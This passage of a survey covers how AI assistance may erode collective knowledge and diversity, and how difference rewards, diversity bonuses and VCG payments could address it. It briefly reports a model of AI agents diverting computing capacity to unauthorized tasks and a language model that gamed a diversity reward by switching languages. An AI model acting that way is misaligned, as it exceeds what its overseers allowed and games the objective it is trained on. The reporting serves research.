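| 0 | 0.125 | 58% | 71% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 52% | 85% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 46% | 92% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 35% | 97% | 0.34 |
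| 8 | 0.0003 | 18% | 99.7% | 0.18 |

Moderately accurate advice helps, but very accurate advice eventually leaves people worse off than no advice at all. The first generation would not notice the harm because they would still have their predecessors' general knowledge. If advice of accuracy 8 arrived suddenly, their welfare would jump from 0.41 to 0.58, and they would rate the advice highly.

Improving the advice eventually lowers welfare because the direct benefit shrinks while the indirect loss grows. Going from 97% to 99.7% accuracy adds little direct benefit. Better advice also reduces general knowledge, and this loss becomes more serious as knowledge gets scarcer, because each remaining piece is worth more. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how much people know without effort, there is a single best level of accuracy. With some parameters, that level is zero.

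### When knowledge collapses

In the table, knowledge shrinks gradually and disappears only as accuracy grows without limit. Knowledge can collapse suddenly only if effort responds very strongly to its reward. In the model, the elasticity of effort is ε = 1/(α − 1), and the critical value is 4.

That number comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain general knowledge with the effort people choose when almost none is left. Keeping a small stock K from shrinking takes effort proportional to K², while people choose effort proportional to K^(ε/2), because P(K) behaves like √K near zero. If ε is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than required effort as K shrinks, and the remaining knowledge disappears. This condition is demanding, because with an elasticity of 4, halving the reward for effort would reduce effort by about 94%.

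When ε exceeds 4 and advice is not too accurate, a community can settle at either a high level of knowledge or zero. It reaches the high level only if it starts above a tipping point. More accurate advice raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until, at a critical accuracy, the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, every community ends at zero, however much it knew at the start. The long-run level of knowledge therefore drops abruptly, and a gentle decline beforehand would not show how close the drop was.

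Acemoglu and colleagues propose making the AI's advice less accurate by adding random noise. For the case with a tipping point, they derive a two-phase policy. A regulator first withholds all advice, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. Once knowledge is safely above the tipping point, the regulator allows advice up to the accuracy that maximizes long-run welfare. A community that still has enough knowledge can skip the first phase, and no noise is needed if its AI is already less accurate than that limit. The policy works only if knowledge would recover without AI.

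The proof that this policy is optimal uses average welfare over an endless future, so people's losses during the moratorium don't affect the result, even if the moratorium lasts for decades. The cap also leaves a limited margin for error. As communities become very large, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the critical accuracy. If α is 1.2, that limit is 83% of the critical accuracy, so a regulator who set the cap a quarter too high would cause the collapse.

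Better sharing of what people learn, represented by a larger N, has no such drawback. It always raises welfare at the high level of knowledge and makes collapse less likely. But the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of N, so a community would have to be vastly larger to tolerate moderately better advice.

### Evidence from Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Reddit

Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate their model from data. They cite falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as signs that the process may already be under way. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls this evidence "suggestive".

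Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026). This is the best-known figure, and it comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), who compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms. The drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages and among newer users, according to research summarized in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

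In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025 to find which kinds disappeared. They used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 of the Python questions. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in topics that Stack Overflow already covered extensively, where a language model would have had the most material to learn from.

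These figures are shares, so they don't show that people now ask more hard questions. If total volume fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced questions fell even though their share rose. When a beginner doesn't post a question, knowledge isn't necessarily lost, because the site may already have an answer from years ago.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found evidence against a decline on Reddit, a large discussion site. The study compared 26 communities that offer practical advice with 90 hobby communities, which AI is less likely to replace, and measured how posting changed between December 2021 to May 2022 and the same months a year later. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts could have hidden a decline, but their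 share rose only an estimated 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. It would have taken a difference of 5.1 points to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Posting trends in different types of community were already diverging by as much as the effects reported in published studies. In communities devoted to casual curiosity, for example, posts fell by 18.3% after the launch, but those communities had already been shrinking at about that rate. These results raise doubts about the 25% figure for Stack Overflow, since a comparison with other websites cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. The figure could still be right, because programmers may have switched to AI sooner than people with legal or medical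 questions, and Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison covers only the first six months.

The Wikipedia evidence is weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues (2025) as showing that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Ibrahim and Zaki, citing the same research, describe the effects on contributions as bounded.

None of these studies measures the stock of general knowledge. They count new posts, which add to the stock, but the model's prediction also depends on how quickly existing knowledge becomes obsolete. Kallel and El Louadi point out that people may now be sharing the same reasoning in private chats or company wikis, where researchers cannot see it. Fewer public posts would then make knowledge less accessible, which is a real loss, but people would still have it.

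### Which assumptions the result needs

Kallel and El Louadi regard the elasticity of effort as the model's most important unknown. They expect it to differ widely between fields, because licenses, liability and reputations keep doctors and lawyers learning even when a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that professional standards can prevent collapse. But when the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice still lowers general knowledge, as in the table, where the elasticity is 1. High professional standards therefore make collapse less likely but don't remove the externality.

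The two papers define the elasticity differently. Kallel and El Louadi mean how much effort responds to the accuracy of AI, while the threshold of 4 applies to how much effort responds to its reward. Researchers could estimate the first by comparing workplaces that adopt AI at different times, but they couldn't compare the result directly with 4.

The model also assumes that everyone in a generation is alike and learns for immediate private benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts, who teach and maintain standards because they care about apprentices or their own reputation. AI advice doesn't weaken those motives. The same objection applies to people who learn out of curiosity.

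In one extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady flow of general knowledge that doesn't depend on people's learning effort. They have AI-generated data in mind, but Robbins notes that experts would play the same mathematical role. With any such flow, knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it, and a community may get stuck at a low level. How low depends on how much the experts contribute, which neither Robbins nor Acemoglu and colleagues estimate.

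A more serious objection is that AI itself produces general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist, and mention similar systems in mathematics. AI can also help people turn private solutions into public documentation. In the extension with AI-generated data, the flow of new knowledge is constant, so better AI advice brings no extra discoveries, but in reality the same progress may improve both. Acemoglu and colleagues allow better AI to improve the sharing of human knowledge, and find that knowledge still vanishes in the long run if this improvement is slow enough. They don't study what happens if AI's own discoveries grow quickly as its advice improves, in which case general knowledge could rise.

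Another extension lets learning about one's own situation contribute less directly to general knowledge. If the contribution is proportional to e^β instead of e, the critical elasticity becomes 4/β. With β at 0.5, collapse requires an elasticity above 8. The threshold is higher because, with a weaker link, even a little effort keeps the public pool supplied.

The model's assumption that advice is worthless without general knowledge deserves as much scrutiny, because it is why welfare falls to zero even though the advice is nearly perfect. A patient can benefit from the right pill without understanding the disease, and a user needs even less understanding when an AI agent carries out its own recommendation. If advice has some value on its own, people could lose their general knowledge and still be fairly well off, at least while the AI remained reliable.

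### Other sources of collective loss

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) traces the harm to the AI's training data. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when developers train models on the output of earlier models. In the paper's game, two people produce something together and share its benefit equally. Each can do human work, use AI or do nothing. Human work takes more effort than using AI, and AI output gets worse as more people use it.

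In one of their numerical cases, two human workers each spend 2 in effort. Each receives a benefit of 4.5, half from their own work and half from their partner's, for a net payoff of 2.5. Using AI takes only 1.5 in effort, and at first the work is just as good, so the first user gets 3. As others follow, the quality of AI work declines until half the population uses AI and AI work contributes 0.5 less to each person's payoff than human work does. An AI user then saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 in output, so nobody has a reason to switch. But the user's partner also loses 0.5 and gets none of the savings. Average welfare settles at 2.25, below the 2.5 that everyone had before AI.

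Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people would have done the task without AI and the population ends up with a stable mixture of human and AI work. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings, AI raises welfare even if its quality suffers. The result depends on AI quality falling as use increases. The model leaves out better training methods and data filtering, which can offset the decline. AI systems have improved even as AI text has spread across the internet.

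What to charge for depends on where the harm arises. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, it arises when someone stops learning, even if nobody publishes the AI's answer. In Baumann and colleagues' model, it arises when AI output enters future training data, so labeling that output and excluding it may be enough. A charge on every use would then discourage harmless private uses too.

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, combines three harms in one tax formula: the greater risk of a crisis in which many people depend on the same failing AI, the loss of people who can check its output without help, and the pressure on competitors to use AI just to keep up. The tax should rise during long periods without failures, because people then grow more confident and more dependent. Meng illustrates the theory with simulations and does not estimate any of the tax's three parts from data.

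### What a developer would need to know

In the example with 1,000 people, the developer knows the harm is 5. For a real assistant, the developer would have to estimate how much one more answer changes what people learn or write, how long that change lasts, and how much it matters to everyone else. For knowledge, Kallel and El Louadi list the elasticity of effort, the rate at which knowledge becomes obsolete, how much effort adds to the public stock of knowledge, and the value of that stock to society. They consider how much effort adds to the stock the hardest to measure, because people who adopt AI may change both how much they learn and how much they share.

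The charge would also have to distinguish between answers. Meng's test is whether an interaction makes the user better able to do the task without help. A worked explanation might pass, while a finished solution to the same problem might not. If both answers carried the same charge, the developer would have no reason to prefer the explanation.

Harm and approval must then be on the same scale, and standard reward models don't provide one. Their training depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the scores can't be used to tell whether one user gains more than another. Someone has to decide how much lost knowledge or diversity equals one unit of reward, and the choice of social welfare function affects that decision. Another problem is working out how much of a harm that many responses cause together to attribute to a single response.

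Even an accurate charge can have side effects. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing capacity from useful work to unauthorized tasks, which raises the risk of a loss to everyone. In a numerical example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity raises overall human welfare if it applies to one industry but lowers it if it applies to the other. This happens because more AI in one industry can raise the price of the other's product, which gives the AI agents there more reason to do useful work. A developer who looked only at the charged industry would miss this effect.

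### Why a company would not charge itself

Suppose that ten companies each serve 100 of the 1,000 people in the example. If one company withholds a single answer, its customer loses 3 and the population avoids a harm of 5, but the company's own customers receive only 0.5 of that 5. Even a company that cared only about its customers, and about all of them equally, would therefore provide the answer. Withholding it would be worthwhile only if the company served more than 60% of the population.

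A profit-seeking company has even less reason to limit its AI's accuracy, because people benefit from its restraint even if they switch to a competitor that gives better answers. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no private developer has an incentive to degrade its own product and that a worldwide limit on accuracy would be very hard to agree on and enforce. They see more promise in rules for particular professions and better ways to share verified knowledge. Fetzer adds in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that financial markets reward companies much more for private predictions about individuals than for checking and maintaining shared knowledge.

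Developers have some interest in maintaining public knowledge because they train their models on it. Han and colleagues mention that OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its data. But a company that paid people to keep writing public answers would also be paying for its competitors' training data. An outside authority could impose the same charge on every company, but it would depend on the companies for much of the information about harm, and each would have a reason to underreport it.

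## Giving each answer its share of a population outcome

A developer who has measured a collective effect and put a value on it has one number for the whole population, but training requires a number for each answer. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) poses this problem for any large system of learning agents. The designer has a score, G, for the behavior of the whole system and must choose a reward for each agent so that agents pursuing their own rewards also produce a high G.

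The obvious choice is to reward every agent with G. This gives no agent a reason to harm the group, but noise from all the others obscures each agent's own contribution. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers to the contested local policy question and G is the sum of their ratings. Replacing one answer B with answer A raises G by 0.05 on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √1,000,000 = 200, which is 4,000 times the effect. The developer would have to average over 16 million repetitions of all million answers to reduce the noise to the size of the effect.

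### The difference reward

The difference reward is the population outcome with an agent's action minus the outcome without it:

Δᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions except i's)

If agent i changes its action while the others keep theirs, Δᵢ and G change by the same amount, because the second term of Δᵢ does not depend on i's action. Any such change that raises Δᵢ therefore also raises G. This works like a corrective charge, except that the agent is also rewarded for any benefit it brings to others.

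The difference reward is also much easier to learn from. In the example, the ratings of the other 999,999 answers appear in both terms and cancel, leaving only the answer's own rating. This reduces the reward's standard deviation from 200 to 0.2, so averaging 16 ratings gives the same precision as averaging 16 million repetitions did before.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, give a more general rule. A designer can subtract from G any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Under some approximations, subtracting the average of G over all the actions the agent could have taken removes the most noise. They tested this with up to 1,000 agents, each deciding whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents rewarded with G had trouble learning. Agents rewarded with G minus the average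 did best, and at 1,000 agents they outperformed a simple search by a factor of about twenty.

The guarantee covers only one change at a time. If several agents each make a change that would have raised G by itself, the changes together can still lower it. Even when no single agent can raise G, a coordinated change by many might.

### A test with 168 bar-goers

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested the idea on a version of a well-known puzzle about a bar that is pleasant only when moderately full. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents picks one of seven nights to attend. A night with x people is worth x · exp(−x/6) to the group, which is highest when six people come. Each agent estimates the reward from each night, updates the estimate after each visit, and favors the nights with the highest estimates, experimenting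 less over time.

The experiment compared three rewards. Under the global reward, every agent received the week's total value, summed over all seven nights. Under the equal split, the agents who came on a given night shared that night's value equally. Under the difference reward, each agent received the week's total minus what the total would have been if that agent had stayed away. In one version all nights counted equally, and in another only one night had any value.

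| Reward | Weeks to reach the best outcome, one night counts | Weeks, all nights count | Value in a typical run at week 2,000, all nights count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | about 250 | under 220 | 13.05 |
| Global reward | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Equal split | not reached | not reached | 3.25 |

Rewarding everyone with the global score was therefore five times slower in one case and more than 30 times slower in the other. The equal split did worst, and its results declined over time. When x people come on a night, each person's share is exp(−x/6). This share is always larger on an emptier night, so people spread out until about 24 came each night, four times the best number.

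With the difference reward, six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh. An agent who left the crowd for a quiet night would have made that night slightly worse and received a negative reward. This arrangement maximizes the total, although the total does not depend on which agents end up in the crowd. Each agent needed little information, because its reward depended only on attendance on the night it chose.

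### Adding diversity to the policy example

The same method can make a training objective count homogenization. Let N be the number of answers so far and pₖ the share of type k. Suppose that someone has decided to value diversity, meaning the probability that two random answers differ, at 0.25 per answer:

G = sum of ratings + 0.25 · N · (1 − Σpₖ²)

The difference reward for one more answer is its own rating plus the change it causes in the diversity term. If nₖ is the number of answers of type k, then N(1 − Σpₖ²) equals N − Σnₖ²/N. Adding one answer of type k raises N by 1 and nₖ² by 2nₖ + 1. When N is large, the whole expression rises by about 1 + Σpₖ² − 2pₖ. Multiplying by 0.25 and rearranging gives

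bonus for type k ≈ 0.5 · (Σpₖ² − pₖ) + 0.25 · (1 − Σpₖ²)

The scores below omit the second part because it is the same for every answer and so doesn't affect which one is best. With shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, Σpₖ² is 0.415. Answer A scores 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.415 − 0.45) = 0.6825, B scores 0.6325 and C scores 0.7575. C has the lowest ratings but now ranks first, as it would with any value of diversity above about 0.143 per answer.

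But not everyone should get C. If they did, diversity would be zero and G would be 0.60 per answer, compared with 0.81 at the start. The bonus shrinks as C spreads, as the table shows for a population in which A and B split the remaining answers equally.

| Share of C | Bonus for C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1575 | 0.6825 | 0.6325 | 0.7575 |
| 20% | 0.0800 | 0.6800 | 0.6300 | 0.6800 |
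| One third | 0 | 0.7000 | 0.6500 | 0.6000 |
| 50% | −0.0625 | 0.7625 | 0.7125 | 0.5375 |

If the developer keeps updating the shares, the system settles where all three scores are equal, at about 43% A, 33% B and 23% C. That mix has the highest G possible for a system that treats all users alike, 0.82 per answer. Average approval is 0.66, compared with 0.6675 for the original mix, and is 0.04 below what A alone would achieve.

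The ranking depends heavily on what counts as a different answer. If B and C have a similarity of 0.8, as in the earlier calculation, C is no longer rare in substance. The scores become 0.7185 for A, 0.6285 for B and 0.6135 for C, and A ranks first again.

An objective like this can also make another population-level harm worse. If the assistant can tell the two groups apart, the best policy is to give A to everyone in L and divide R between B and C. G then rises to 0.92 per answer. The answers are varied, but L and R no longer share any of them. A developer who cares about polarization has to include it in G separately.

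The bonus would also reward C if C were rare only because it is wrong. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, modeled a rule that avoids this for people predicting yes-or-no events. It rewards a correct prediction only if fewer than half of the others were also correct. When 10,000 independent factors influenced the outcome, the group's vote was almost always correct under this rule, compared with about 65% of the time when everyone who was right shared a fixed prize. The rule requires that the correct answer eventually become known, so it could apply to forecasts but not to a dispute about what a town should want.

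### Set-level rewards for language models

Researchers already train language models with set-level rewards, which score a group of responses together. Many of these methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and each receives a score. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

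*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that adding the group's diversity to every score has no effect, because the same amount is added to the average and cancels. Each response therefore needs its own credit. *SetPO* (2026) credits each response with the full group's diversity minus the group's diversity without that response, which is a difference reward. For pairwise diversity, a response's average distance from the others works equally well, because it gives the same credit within a group once the scores are standardized.

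*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the responses into many overlapping sets, scores each set, and credits each response with the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. Suppose a model writes four equally good metaphors for time, three comparing it to a river and one to a thief. The sets are pairs, and a pair scores 1 if its metaphors differ and 0 otherwise. Three of the six possible pairs contain the thief and score 1, so the overall average is 0.5 and the thief's credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each river is in one pair that scores 1 and two that score 0, so its credit is 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17.

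Poly-EPO multiplies a set's diversity by its average quality, so even a failed response can earn credit for making its set more varied. In the example, a thief metaphor with a quality of 0 would still receive 0.25. This makes sense for the reasoning tasks Orney and colleagues designed the method for, such as mathematics problems, where a new approach may be worth developing even if the first attempt fails. It is less suitable for advice, since some user would receive the failed answer.

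### How DARLING works

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that scores each response separately for quality and diversity. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgments clusters those that mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the fraction of the other responses that fall outside its cluster. DARLING multiplies this fraction by a reward model's quality score, so a worthless response gets no reward for being unusual. It then subtracts the average for the eight responses and updates the model as GRPO does.

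If the eight responses to the policy question were four As, three Bs and one C, an A would differ from four of the other seven and score 0.70 × 4/7 = 0.40. A B would score 0.46 and the C would score 0.60. Multiplying approval by diversity is convenient because the developer has no weight to set, but it also means that nobody decides how much approval to give up for diversity. Adding the two scores allows a weight and worked nearly as well in Li and colleagues' tests.

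The DARLING paper compares its method with GRPO that rewarded only quality, using two Llama models trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The table shows how many answers with distinct meanings the models gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, and how often GPT-4o preferred their responses on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
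|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 8B, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B before training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 70B, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING kept or increased diversity and also improved quality, probably because a model that tries more kinds of response finds more good ones. The gain in quality did not appear on a set of hard prompts, where the 8B model won 31.1% of comparisons after DARLING and 33.9% after training on quality alone, a difference within the margin of error. When asked for one place to buy a leather wallet, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it answered Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

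The choice of diversity measure also mattered. Li and colleagues tried rewarding four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On mathematics problems, the model learned to get this reward by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

GRPO also distorts diversity rewards. An unusual response makes the other responses in its group more distant from their neighbors, which raises their scores and therefore the average that GRPO subtracts. That average now depends on the response's own content, which violates Tumer and Wolpert's condition. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that in a group of K responses, a pairwise diversity bonus has only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight, which is 43% for eight responses and zero for two. The paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, rewards each response for its marginal contribution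 to the group's reward. When the reward was quality times diversity, models trained with GRPO collapsed onto a few answers in every run, while those trained with Team-GRPO stayed diverse.

DARLING uses GRPO's average, but its answers stayed diverse. One reason may be that Li and colleagues dropped the step in which GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. With that step included, the 8B model gave only 3.35 distinct answers.

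### Where the diversity goes

A reward for diversity may have to make up for losses from earlier training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models. The Think version first learned to imitate reasoning examples written by just two other models, and lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning at that stage and little afterwards. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost 38% at the imitation stage, then a further 23 percentage points in training on preferences. In the end, Think kept 38% of the original diversity and Instruct 34%.

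Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average but were much less accurate. The comparison suggests that narrow training examples cause early losses, but it can't prove this, partly because Instruct started from Think's weights after the imitation stage and recovered some of what Think had lost.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained in a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained in one programming test. Restoring all of the original diversity would therefore bring back many errors. Their measures also can't show which viewpoints have disappeared, which may matter more for contested questions than the amount of variation.

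Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how maximizing average reward can itself narrow a model's answers. In their simplified model of training, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' shares changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an answer's share and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two equally good answers have shares of 50% and 30%, and a bad answer has the remaining 20%, both good answers earn the same above-average reward, but the more common one gains faster because the model produces it and is rewarded for it more often. The effect requires some worse answers, since otherwise no answer's reward exceeds the average.

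The proposed remedy is to divide an answer's reward by how common it is in the group. On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, the trained model found 90% of the valid solutions, compared with 32% under ordinary GRPO. In theory, each answer's share becomes proportional to its reward, which in the policy example would be 36% A, 33% B and 31% C. A diversity value of 0.25 can't justify that much C, and a bad answer rated 0.2 would also keep a sizable share. The method also has to count how often each answer occurs, which is difficult when no two essays are the same.

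### Rewarding diversity without quality

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied conversations of 200 to 1,000 rounds, with no set topic, among three copies of a language model. The models kept using new words, but what they said stayed within a narrow range of meanings. One of the thirteen remedies the researchers tried was to reward diversity directly. At each step, a small model produced six continuations and received a higher reward for those that differed from recent messages, from the start of the conversation and from what the other copies were saying.

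It was the only remedy that made separate conversations significantly more different from one another. But the text had degenerated into repetition, often of nonsense, that differed from one conversation to the next. The reward didn't measure quality, and its only safeguard, a penalty for straying from the original model, was too weak to keep the text coherent. This was a single design tested on one small model, so the result doesn't rule out better designs, but it shows that a diversity score can improve without any useful increase in diversity.

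### From one prompt to a whole population

All of these training methods compare responses to the same prompt or within the same conversation. Diversity among samples for one prompt matches diversity across users only if users send similar prompts and use the answers unedited. If one person asks for a story about a lighthouse and another asks for one about a bakery, both may receive the same plot, but the training never compares their stories. People also edit what they receive, and the model's samples don't reflect the variety those edits add or remove.

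The samples also come from a single model, while the population reads and writes many other texts. Suppose an assistant gives A, B and C equally often but supplies only a tenth of all answers, and everyone else gives A. A reward based on the assistant's own samples would not favor C, but one based on the population's shares would give C a bonus of 0.42.

A more general form of the same bonus could work across a whole population. For any text, the bonus is 0.5 times the average similarity between two texts in the population minus this text's average similarity to the others. A developer could estimate it by comparing each new text with a random sample of recent ones, just as the agents at the bar needed to know only one night's attendance. The sample would have to cover different prompts and include what people finally published or sent, along with texts by people who use other systems or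 none. A company logs its own answers, but it usually sees little of what users do with them and even less of what people write elsewhere.

Some users also have to receive the rarer answer. A user who gets C instead of A receives an answer with 0.10 lower approval, for the benefit of other people who will never know. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a reward that might avoid this problem. The model lists several answers in one response, and the reward increases with each valid answer it includes. Every user could then see A, B and C and choose among them. However, this training requires a list of the valid answers, which doesn't exist for most contested questions.

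### Wrong counterfactuals and late effects

Deleting an answer from a log doesn't necessarily show what would have happened without it. Wolpert and colleagues' calculation removes an agent's action and holds everything else fixed, even if the result could never have occurred. This means the designer doesn't have to model how the system works, but the reward is certain to be aligned with G only if the calculation removes everything the action affected. At the bar, one agent's choice hardly affected anyone else's, but an assistant's answer may have more influence. If three readers repeat it in their own posts, deleting the original leaves three copies and captures only about a quarter of its effect on diversity.

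If the developer can observe G and has to guess only what it would have been without the answer, a wrong guess doesn't change the ranking of answers as long as it is off by the same amount for every possible answer. If the guess is too high for some answers and too low for others, the ranking will favor the wrong ones. For polarization or lost knowledge, nobody can observe what a single answer does to G, so the developer has to estimate G both with and without the answer using a model of the population. Any mistake in that model about how answers affect people then goes directly into the training.

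Simulation is one way to build such a model. Wolpert and Tumer caution that agents trained on a simulation depend heavily on its details being right. Those details can be wrong, as in the metaphor experiment, where the simulated writers were less diverse than real ones.

Even a correct formula gives wrong scores when its data is out of date. If C's share has risen from 10% to 50% since the developer last updated the log, C still scores 0.7575 when it should score 0.5375. The system keeps recommending C until the next update and may then swing back toward A. More frequent updates would solve this for diversity, which a developer can measure immediately. They wouldn't help with effects that take months to appear, because by then the model, its users and the political situation have all changed, and the developer can't tell which of millions of answers contributed. A developer could train on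 an early sign of such an effect, but only after learning which signs are reliable. Kong and colleagues regard how people and language models behave together in the long run as an open question that requires following both over time.

The calculation also assumes that the ratings in G are honest. Wolpert and Tumer did not need a method for encouraging honesty, because the designer of an artificial system controls the agents' entire "psychology". A developer has that control over the assistant but not over the people who rate its answers.

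## Designing rules for people and companies that act strategically

A well-chosen objective can still fail because of how people and companies respond to it. Raters may misreport their opinions to influence the result, creators may produce whatever scores well, and a company that ignores the objective may win customers from one that follows it. Mechanism design is the study of rules that still work when people and companies act this way. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports.

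### A payment equal to the loss one causes

The best-known strategyproof rule is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which combines a choice with a payment. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, set out its standard form. Each party reports how much it values every possible outcome, and the rule selects the outcome a* with the highest total. Party i then pays

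pᵢ = max_b Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(b) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*)

The first term is the most the other parties could have had if i had not taken part, and the second is what they get from the chosen outcome. The payment is therefore the loss that i's presence causes them.

In the contested local policy example, suppose each group acts as one party and its ratings are amounts of money. Honest reports add up to 1.40 for answer A, 1.30 for B and 1.20 for C, so A wins. Without L, R would have chosen B, which it values at 0.65, instead of A, which it values at 0.50, so L pays the difference of 0.15. R pays nothing, because L would have chosen A anyway.

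Now suppose R reports 0 for A and 1 for B, and B wins. Without payments, this lie gains R 0.15. With payments, R owes the 0.25 that L loses when B replaces A. That leaves R with 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40, less than the 0.50 it would have had by reporting honestly.

No other lie benefits a group either. A group's report can change which answer wins, but the price it faces for each answer depends only on the other group's report. The prices shown here assume that the other group reports honestly.

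| Answer | Value to L | Price for L | L keeps | Value to R | Price for R | R keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both groups do best with A, and honest reports produce A.

Under the VCG rule, a party keeps the total value of the chosen outcome minus the best total that the others could have had alone, which for L is 1.40 − 0.65 = 0.75. This has the same form as the difference reward, so a party gains only by raising the total. To calculate the total without a party, the VCG rule finds the best outcome for the others again, whereas Wolpert and Tumer hold the others' actions fixed. VCG payments also give people whose goals the designer doesn't know a reason to report honestly, which the difference reward was not designed to do. An authority that sets a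 corrective charge must already know the harm, but the VCG rule calculates it from the reports of those who bear it.

### Why payments rarely fit AI feedback

Payments are most practical when a few organizations share a model. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that commission one fine-tuned model and split the cost. They prove that without payments, a group can gain by understating how much it values its least favorite response, as long as it prefers some responses to others and gives no response a value of zero.

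The policy example shows why even a small lie can help R. Under the training penalty used earlier, honest ratings give answer A a share of about 59%. If R reports 0.45 for A instead of 0.50, A's share falls to 53%, and R's true average rating of the answers rises from 0.559 to 0.568. R gains without changing which answer comes first, because training shifts the whole mix of answers.

Sun and colleagues adapted VCG payments to include this penalty and proved that honesty is then each group's best strategy. They also tested the payments with Llama 2 7B models and two simulated groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other humorous ones. A group could get a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or its disagreement with the other group, but the extra payment outweighed the benefit in every case. To save computation, they chose among ready-made blends of two models instead of training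 a new one for each report.

Calculating exact payments takes a lot of compute because the developer must find out which model the others would have had without each group. For ten groups, that means ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training runs but loses the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, although the developer may sometimes have to pay a group instead of charging it.

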